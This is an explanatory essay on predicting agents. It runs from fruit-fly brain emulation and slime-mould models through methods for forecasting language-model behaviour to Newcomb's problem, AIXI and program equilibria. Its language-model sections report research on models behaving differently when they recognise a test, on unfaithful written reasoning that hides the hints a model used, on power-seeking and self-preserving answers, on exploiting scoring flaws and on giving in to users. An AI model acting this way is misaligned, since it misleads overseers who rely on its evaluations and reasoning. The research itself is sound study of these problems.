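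These few neurons don't specify how to move six legs. The scan behind the wiring diagram covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons in the rest of the body. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the movement patterns come from the body model. The simulated brain may determine when the fly walks and which way it turns, but the realistic stepping is not evidence that the brain's wiring can produce a walk.

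Press reports also made the virtual fly sound better tested than it was. Cuarto Poder says it reproduces behaviour with 91% accuracy, but that figure matches the one Shiu and colleagues reported for the brain model before it had a body. Futurism's figure of 95% matches the result of their test of 106 cell types. Neither figure measures how closely the virtual fly's walking or grooming resembles a real fly's. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for the new part that connects the model to the body.

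In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd simulated animal to show how misleading such displays can be. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The animal walked very realistically. They call it "biologically meaningless" because the training could produce a good walk even with the wrong animal's nervous system. Eon reportedly doesn't train its controller this way, but its fly also gets much of its realism from parts outside the wiring diagram.

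A new map of the male fly's central nervous system inspired more demonstrations in 2026, with virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for their source code and concluded that most of those he could check didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one fly that played Beat Saber, a game about slashing blocks in time to music, said that it had overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It also made little use of what it saw. (Mineault adds that these virtual brains are not conscious.)

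A better test of a virtual fly would be to silence a neuron in the program, predict how the fly's walking will change, and then silence the same neuron in living flies. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding. In living flies, they silenced six types of neuron that the model predicted were needed for a normal response to water, and for five of the six, the flies then extended the proboscis less often.

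### Slime mould in a maze

Some mechanistic predictions require much less information. Audere's example was a fungus solving a maze, probably the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which is a single-celled organism and not a fungus. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how it first spreads through the whole maze as a network of tubes, then withdraws from the dead ends and longer routes until mainly the shortest path between pieces of food remains.

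A tube-flow model can predict this with two rules and no mention of a goal. Fluid flows more easily through short, wide tubes than through long, narrow ones, and tubes that carry more fluid grow wider while the others shrink. In a simple version, the flow through a tube is

Q = Dp / L,

where p is the difference in pressure between its ends, L is its length and D measures how easily fluid passes through it. D rises when it is smaller than the flow and falls when it is larger.

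Suppose two equally wide tubes connect two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. The shorter tube carries twice as much fluid at first. If each tube's D then adjusts to match the flow it has just carried, the shorter tube has twice the D and half the length, so it carries four times as much. The ratio doubles every round and reaches 1,024 to 1 by the tenth, when the longer tube has effectively disappeared.

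Someone who assumed that the slime mould wanted the shortest route would predict the same result, but couldn't predict from that goal alone how long it should take. The tube-flow model predicts this too. If one tube is only 5% longer than the other, the ratio grows by 5% a round, and the shorter tube needs 48 rounds to carry ten times as much fluid. If one tube is twice as long, the shorter one needs four rounds. Two routes of nearly equal length should therefore coexist for much longer.

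Hallgren says that the slime mould quickly finds the second-best route when researchers cut the best one, but in the simple model, a tube that has vanished completely can never grow back. The modeller would have to add a rule for growing new tubes.

These few rules are enough because the question is narrow. Which tube survives depends mainly on the tubes' lengths, and most of the cell's chemistry doesn't change the answer. Hallgren argues more generally that describing something as an agent is a way of compressing its behaviour, and that researchers should choose whichever description predicts what they want to know. Biologists who want to know how the slime mould will respond to something new might therefore do better to treat it as pursuing goals.

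### The data a copy would need

All these models are approximations, including those their makers call simulations or emulations. A faithful copy would include every detail that affects behaviour, so it would also behave correctly in situations nobody had tested. Shiu and colleagues' model already behaves incorrectly in experiments that involve a neuron like Phantom.

Shiu and colleagues' program takes about five minutes to simulate one second of a fly's neural activity on a single processor thread, so computing power is not the main obstacle at this level of detail. A more detailed model would take longer to run, but researchers mostly lack the numbers to put into it.

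To copy a particular fly, researchers would need to know the strength and sign of its connections, the electrical properties of its neurons, and its gap junctions, which don't show up in the existing brain images. They would also need to know where its neuropeptides go and which neurons respond to them, how its connections change as it learns, and how its body works. They would need the state of all this at the moment the copy starts, including how hungry the fly is.

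Current data come from many animals. The worm atlas combines data from 113 worms, and the fly models combine one animal's wiring with measurements from others. Such combined data may be good enough to predict what flies usually do, but they can't produce a copy of a particular fly. Researchers map a fly's wiring by cutting its brain into thousands of thin slices, so to copy that fly they would first have to make every measurement that requires it to be alive.

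Researchers might not need to test every pair of neurons separately. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) uses the wiring to predict that much of the fly brain's activity happens in small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another. If so, researchers could study one group at a time. But they would still have to activate neurons in living flies to check whether the groups are as independent as the wiring suggests.

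## Language models: a target that can be copied exactly

A developer can copy a language model by copying a file, whereas biologists cannot yet make the measurements they would need to copy a particular fly. The file holds the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to any text. Given the same text, two copies assign the same probabilities to every possible next word, apart from tiny rounding differences. Simulation, which Audere could illustrate only with idealised agents, is therefore routine for language models, although these models still surprise the companies that make them.

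A copy only shows what the model does with the inputs somebody tries, and users will think of conversations that no tester did. Chance also limits prediction, because the software usually picks each word at random, using the model's probabilities. If a model asked to name an animal gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a copy will give the same probabilities but won't show which answer a particular user will get.

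Small tests also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will find none 99% of the time, while a service that handles a million queries a day will produce about ten daily. Finally, a model may act differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

### Replaying real conversations

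Developers can reduce some of these problems by running the copy on realistic inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations from a recent model, remove identifying details, and cut each one short. The unreleased model then writes the next response. The researchers look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they check their estimates against the same measurements on real traffic.

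For GPT-5.4, the researchers looked at the kinds of behaviour whose rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts. OpenAI also reports that models don't seem able to distinguish the replayed conversations from real ones, so recognising a test should distort the results less.

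Replaying old conversations tests an exact copy of the model but only approximates the conversations it will have with users. Each replayed conversation contains what a user wrote to an older model, and the same user might have written something else to the new one. Old conversations also can't include uses that people discover only because the new model is more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't use the method because the conversations are private.

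### Forecasting rare failures

Replaying more conversations finds rarer failures, but nobody can replay as many as a popular model will have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that don't occur in the test.

Their method relies on a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response will show the behaviour in question. A tester learns little from one harmless response, because the chance of a harmful one may be one in a hundred for one query and one in a billion for another. With a copy of the model, researchers can measure such differences by sampling many responses or by computing the probability of a particular one. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

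Engineers have a similar problem when they have fifty years of river records and need to prepare for a flood that comes once in five hundred years. They use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a set of data follow one of three standard patterns. The engineers only need to know how quickly the highest values thin out, not the shape of the whole distribution.

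Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, for a rescaled version of the elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The assumption then implies that

−log Q(n) = C n<sup>−k</sup>,

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

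Suppose that factor is one half. In the table below, a developer has tested 1,000 queries and extrapolates to larger numbers.

| Number of queries | −log<sub>10</sub> Q(n) | Chance of a harmful response to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 1 in 10 |

The developer would probably see no harmful responses in the test, but should expect some user to find a query that produces them one time in ten.

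Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by a very wide margin. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the rescaled probabilities instead of only the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

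They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 for the simpler method, when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

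A model can also be dangerous even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, but people trying to misuse a model change their queries when the old ones fail. The method also requires a definition of the behaviour in advance, so a developer can't use it to predict a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

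### What people expect of a model

Most people see only a few of a model's answers and guess from them what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates.

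For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT would correctly tell which was which about 81% of the time. It predicted that people would change their minds after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. For example, people learn little about whether a model can answer a hard question when it gets an easy one right, but they lose confidence when it gets the easy one wrong.

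This is sensible reasoning about people, whose abilities tend to go together, but it is less reliable for language models. In one case, people saw Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

A more capable model can even cause more mistakes. Suppose model A can only do arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees A fail at everything else will give it only arithmetic. The same user may conclude that B is good at mathematics in general and give it single-variable calculus too, so B makes more errors in use even though it can do everything A can.

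To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of people's expectations to score eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for medical advice. However, the scores under the heavier weighting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score mostly measures how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong, and that doubt was about the same for all eight models. The scores are better evidence that people were overconfident in every model than that GPT-4 especially misled them.

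People also project their preferences onto models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. The average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's average choice.

One way to avoid relying on such intuitions is to measure a model's abilities separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much each task demands of several general abilities, then trains a program to predict from these ratings whether a model will succeed. It reports that the program predicted well even on new tasks and benchmarks. Separate measurements can show that a model is good at calculus but bad at arithmetic, a combination few people would expect.

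### Asking the model about itself

A user might instead ask the model what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than other models can. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response to a certain prompt would be, then compared its prediction with its actual response. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

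Before any special training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. More data would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

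They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, without training it on any further questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If GPT-4o had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out its second letter, "u". This would also explain why models could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of a response, if they can't run through a long response internally before answering. Self-prediction gave no advantage on whether a model would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5%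 of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

A model's advantage in predicting itself may come simply from running its usual computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, says that Binder and colleagues' result is compatible with this explanation. Song and colleagues, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), compared models' statements about grammar and word prediction with the probabilities the models assigned. A model's statements matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but matched its own no better than this similarity would predict. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to a model's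 access to its own learned concepts. He doesn't think it shows that models are aware of their own processing. This dispute matters less for prediction than for theories of introspection, because projection works when the modeller resembles the target, and a model resembles itself perfectly.

Predicting one short response has little practical use, because a developer can run the prompt instead. It would be more useful to predict how a model tends to behave across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions for twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, across many academic subjects. They then compared several ways of predicting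 which subjects would have the highest rates. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and the models' real behaviour across all the evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
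| Another model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved, on average | 0.53 |

The models gave better predictions when they had more information, but not when the question was about themselves. Other models' measured behaviour predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did, though its accuracy varied greatly between evaluations. The correlation between other models' behaviour and the target's was 0.89 in the evaluation of exploiting flaws, but −0.09 in one evaluation of agents that had to follow a policy. Models differ more in that evaluation, and they also predicted their own behaviour poorly.

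Naming the model in the question did lower the rates it gave for harmful behaviours, to about 15 percentage points below those it gave for AI agents in general. The larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Training a model on its own record improved its predictions of the behaviour it was trained on, but also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described what the model used to do.

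Blandfort and Pawar's results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, because the tasks are different. A model can compute its answer to one prompt while reading it, but its rate of giving in to users is a property of its answers to hundreds of prompts, so no single computation produces it.

A consistent error in a model's predictions is easy to correct. *AgentTime* (2026) asked AI agents how long a task would take them and then timed them. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were typically about three times the actual time, for short and long tasks alike, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias. The forecasts of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were only about 1.3 and 1.4 times the actual time. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

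### Explanations and written reasoning

A model's explanation of one decision may be more useful than its description of its general habits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help others predict what a model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might say whether a patient probably has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

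Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrected, minus any new errors. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models they tested. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Blandfort and Pawar found, but the task was easier because the predictors already knew what the model had done in a very similar case.

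Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers would like to use it to predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when the predictors read this reasoning instead of the explanation. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning, so someone who read it would often have missed what determined the answer.

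Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Earlier evaluations looked for reasoning errors or vulnerability to misleading prompts, but Mayne and colleagues argue that these failures disappear as models improve. A model may therefore pass such a test only because its unfaithful reasoning has become harder to detect. Measuring whether the reasoning improves predictions avoids this problem, although a gain of 37% still leaves most of the errors.

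### The characters a model plays

To model a language model psychologically, we need some idea of where its habits come from. In the essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that language models like GPT have learned to continue any text, including text by or about people with very different aims, so a model can play many characters without sharing any of their goals. On this view, language models are different from the machines early writers on AI risk imagined, which would pursue a goal, obey orders or answer questions. The same ability to continue text lets a model imitate a particular person when given an interview with them.

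*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to modern assistants. They propose that a model learns to play many characters from its initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They therefore suggest predicting what the model will do by asking what the Assistant would do. Anthropic, where they work, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default result of training and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

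The theory predicts that training a model in one area can change its behaviour in others. Suppose developers train a model to write harmful code in response to ordinary requests. A character who does that is probably malicious, so the model should become malicious in other ways too. If the requests explicitly ask for harmful code, a well-meaning character could write the same code, and the effect should disappear. According to *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a short summary of the theory, both predictions hold. A modeller who thought the training only taught a habit of writing bad code would not have predicted this difference. But Marks and colleagues were surveying existing evidence, so the theory explained the results more than it predicted them.

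Blandfort and Pawar's results fit the theory fairly well. If a model learned its idea of the Assistant from text about AI systems, its description of itself should resemble its description of AI agents in general, and the models' descriptions did. The results also show a limit of the theory, because models that play similar characters behaved very differently in some evaluations.

Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology in human terms. This differs from the projection that misled people about GPT-4o, because the Assistant need not resemble the person making the prediction. A reader can predict that Sherlock Holmes will notice the mud on a visitor's boots even if the reader would miss it. The difficulty is identifying the character before seeing what it does. If a helpful model suddenly threatens a user, people can always say afterwards that a different character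 had taken over.

Measurements inside the model could make this less arbitrary. In a study described by Anthropic, researchers mapped how the internal activity of several open models differs between characters, and found a pattern that accompanies Assistant-like behaviour. If that pattern fades before a model starts to behave strangely, a developer could use the fading as a warning.

### Looking inside

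Mechanistic modelling of a language model avoids the biologists' main difficulty, because researchers with the weights can record every artificial neuron on every input, and change any of them, without harming the model. They still have to work out which of the model's billions of numbers matter for the behaviour they want to predict.

An attribution graph traces which internal features contributed to a particular response, and through which other features. For the prompt about Mount Fuji, it might show that a feature for "Fuji" leads to the answer "u", as Binder and colleagues suspected. Researchers could test this by replacing that feature with one for "Etna" and checking whether the answer changes to "t". This would be a real prediction, but only about an altered version of a prompt they had already studied. To predict the response to a different prompt, they would have to show that the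 same features have the same effects there.

An activation probe is better suited to new inputs. It is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a property, such as an intention to deceive, from a model's internal activity. Once trained, it can score any input the model processes.

A probe can be accurate just by picking up information that was already in the input. Singh and colleagues found this problem in a related experiment on introspection. Earlier researchers had given a model false evidence, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and used its internal activity to measure how strongly it held to its original belief. They then had the model predict which of three levels the measurement fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained only on the model's initial representations of "France" and "Rome", before any processing,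 was right 50% of the time. A researcher who wants to show that a probe reads a model's intentions should therefore compare it with a classifier trained only on the input.

Even with a good probe, developers still have to choose inputs, since the probe can only score a prompt that somebody has run. But it may help them find rare failures, because it gives a graded score even when the response looks harmless. Developers could search for the prompts with the highest scores and run the copy on those many more times.

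## Programs that read or run each other

A developer can run a copy of a language model, but not the reverse. When both agents are programs, each may be able to run the other. Exact simulation can fail between two such programs however fast their computers are, even though it seems like the ideal way to predict anything.

### Newcomb's predictor

The best-known perfect predictor comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the closed one. Before the player chooses, a predictor puts the $1 million in the closed box only if it predicts that the player will take only that box.

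If the predictor is never wrong, people who take one box get $1 million and people who take both get $1,000. But the money is already in place when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. The first argument doesn't need a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box yields p × $1,000,000 on average and taking both yields (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so by this argument one box is better whenever p is above 0.5005.

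The story leaves open how the predictor works, but simulating the player would be enough. This would require a complete specification of the player and slightly more computing power than the player uses to decide, which is quite realistic when the player is a program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, asks what a robot should do if another robot has the same code and the same experiences. It is unclear whether each robot should choose as if it were controlling both.

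### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Newcomb's predictor has to know its target in detail beforehand, but Solomonoff induction, an idealised method named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, starts without that knowledge. It considers every program that could be producing the data, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and discards programs that the data contradict. Suppose three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. If the shortest predicts that the next digit is 0 and the other two predict 1, the probability of 0 is 8/11, or about 73%.

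A predictor that always bets on the digit with more weight behind it makes at most 100 mistakes on data from a 100-bit program, however long the program runs. With a suitable way of writing programs, the weights add up to at most 1. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so after m mistakes at most 2<sup>−m</sup> is left. If the program that produces the data is n bits long, its weight of 2<sup>−n</sup> is never eliminated, so m can't be greater than n.

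Marcus Hutter's AIXI uses the same kind of weighting to make decisions. It weighs every computable world it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* notes that AIXI does reasonably well in all of these worlds but is not computable. Newcomb's predictor needs only a little more computing power than its target, but AIXI needs more than any computer could have, because it must weigh infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next digit.

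### A target that does the opposite

Suppose P is a program that reads any target's code and always finishes with the answer "left" or "right". Anyone who has P's code can write the following target, T.

1. Run P on T's own code.
2. If P answers "left", go right. If P answers "right", go left.

Suppose a program P predicts whether other programs will go left or right. A target program T can use a standard programming technique to get its own code, run P on that code, and then do the opposite of what P predicts. Any prediction P makes about T is therefore wrong. The same construction works against every P, so no program can correctly predict all the targets that are able to run it.

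A person can do the same without any computing if the predictor announces its prediction. Someone who hears "you will order coffee" can order tea.

Although T defies P, a second predictor can predict T perfectly by running it, because P always finishes and so T does too. Someone could write a new target that defies the second predictor. A target also can't use this method against P if it can't get P's code or doesn't have time to run it. If P takes a billion steps and the target must act within a million, the target has to act before there is a prediction to contradict. This supports Audere's view that simulation suits targets far less capable than the modeller. Vinge's principle concerns targets that are better than the modeller at some task, whereas T needs no skill beyond running a copy of P.

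Newcomb's predictor is possible as long as the player can't find out the prediction before choosing. If the closed box were made of glass, a contrary player could prove the predictor wrong every time by taking both boxes if the million is there and only the glass box if it is empty.

The same trick shows that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. If one could, a program of some length n could run the method and print the opposite of every digit the method predicted. The method would then be wrong every time, but it can make at most n mistakes about such a program. AIXI isn't computable either, and all of its hypotheses are computable worlds. None of them can contain AIXI itself, so it has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains a second AIXI.

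### Reflective oracles

Two equally powerful agents that try to predict each other run into this problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, got around it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about questions they can't compute. The oracle answers whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some number p, even if that program also consults the oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

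Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make q equal to 1 and 1 − q equal to 0, a contradiction. Assuming that 1 − q is below one half fails in the same way. The oracle must therefore answer yes with probability one half. This is consistent because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

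Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to define an agent like AIXI that considers every world a program could produce with the oracle's help. The agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses now include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an endlessly repeated game will learn to predict each other if each gives at least some probability to the strategy the other is using, a condition they called a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because a player's best reply to a list of strategies the others might be using often isn't on the list. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the list might contain every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also on the list. But if we add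 tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on the list. Reflective oracles made it possible to write a list that contains all computable strategies and the best replies to them.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in. Such players may never learn to act optimally, even with a grain of truth, because a player convinced that an untried action would be disastrous will never try it.

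No computer can be a reflective oracle. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle near the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell when they have settled. The result shows that equally powerful agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't give a practical way to find those beliefs.

### Players who can only watch each other

Foster and Young reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In their example, Alan and Beth each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. Beth buys Alan a treat if the pennies match, and Alan buys Beth one if they don't. The treat is different for each of the four combinations, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

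After ten days Beth seems to be alternating, so Alan expects tails and plays tails. But if Beth also predicts well, she expects this and plays heads, and Alan's prediction is wrong. They can both predict well only if at least one of them plans to choose at random and the other knows the probabilities.

A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. If Beth thinks Alan will play heads with probability 0.127, her values for the four treats have to satisfy

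0.127 × (value of buying a cone) + 0.873 × (value of eating chips) = 0.127 × (value of drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (value of buying a milkshake).

If her values could be any numbers within some range, the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. She will therefore not randomize between heads and tails, and neither will Alan.

This argument assumes that the players don't plan ahead. Foster and Young's theorem also covers patient players, and it holds for every method of learning from the other player's moves. In games like this one, at least one player's prediction errors are certain never to shrink towards zero. Someone watching from outside may do better, because the overall frequencies of heads and tails can settle even while the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

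The theorem is compatible with the results on reflective oracles because almost every number in a continuous range is uncomputable, even with an oracle's help. Players whose payoffs come from such a range are therefore almost never on Leike and colleagues' list.

### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

Foster and Young's players can learn only from moves, but two programs can sometimes read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, cooperating gives the other player $3 and defecting gives oneself $1. Your payoff is listed first.

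| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ordinary players have only one equilibrium, in which both defect, because defecting always earns a player $1 more. Players who submit programs to play for them can also cooperate in equilibrium. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most $1, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

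The same method can support very unequal bargains. Two players could submit programs under which the first cooperates 60% of the time and the second always cooperates, with permanent defection as the penalty for submitting any other program. The first player then gets an average of $3.40 and the second $1.80, both more than the $1 from mutual defection.

A program can easily check whether its opponent is an exact copy, but two programmers will find it hard to coordinate on identical code. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that two programs that cooperate only with exact copies would defect if one contained an extra space. They would also defect if one said "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other stated the same rule in the opposite order. Programs that check an opponent's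 text can also be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament in which some entries checked whether an opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner included such words and defected anyway.

A more natural idea is to predict the other program's choice by running it, and then copy that choice. But if both players submit this program, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever returns a choice.

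### Cooperating with a small probability

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple fix. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulated program also has a chance e of stopping the chain. The chance that the chain reaches at least n simulations is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs finish with probability 1. Adding these chances for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of simulations,

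(1 − e) + (1 − e)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − e)<sup>3</sup> + … = (1 − e) / e.

At e = 0.05 this is 19. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies the one below, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

To see why the program is hard to exploit, suppose its opponent cooperates with probability q. The opponent can't tell whether it is in the real game or a simulation, so q is the same in both. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and the opponent's average payoff is

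3[e + (1 − e)q] + (1 − q) = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)q.

As long as e is below two-thirds, this increases with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. An opponent that always defects gains only a little from the occasional unearned cooperation. A smaller e reduces this gain but makes the programs run for longer.

| e | Expected simulations between two copies | Payoff against a program that always defects | The defector's payoff |
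|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

Because the program responds only to behaviour, extra spaces and other harmless differences in the code don't matter. It does less well with three players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it can't run more than one simulation without risking never halting. If each program had to simulate two others, then at e = 0.05 each run would start 1.9 more runs on average, and the whole process would finish about one time in 19.

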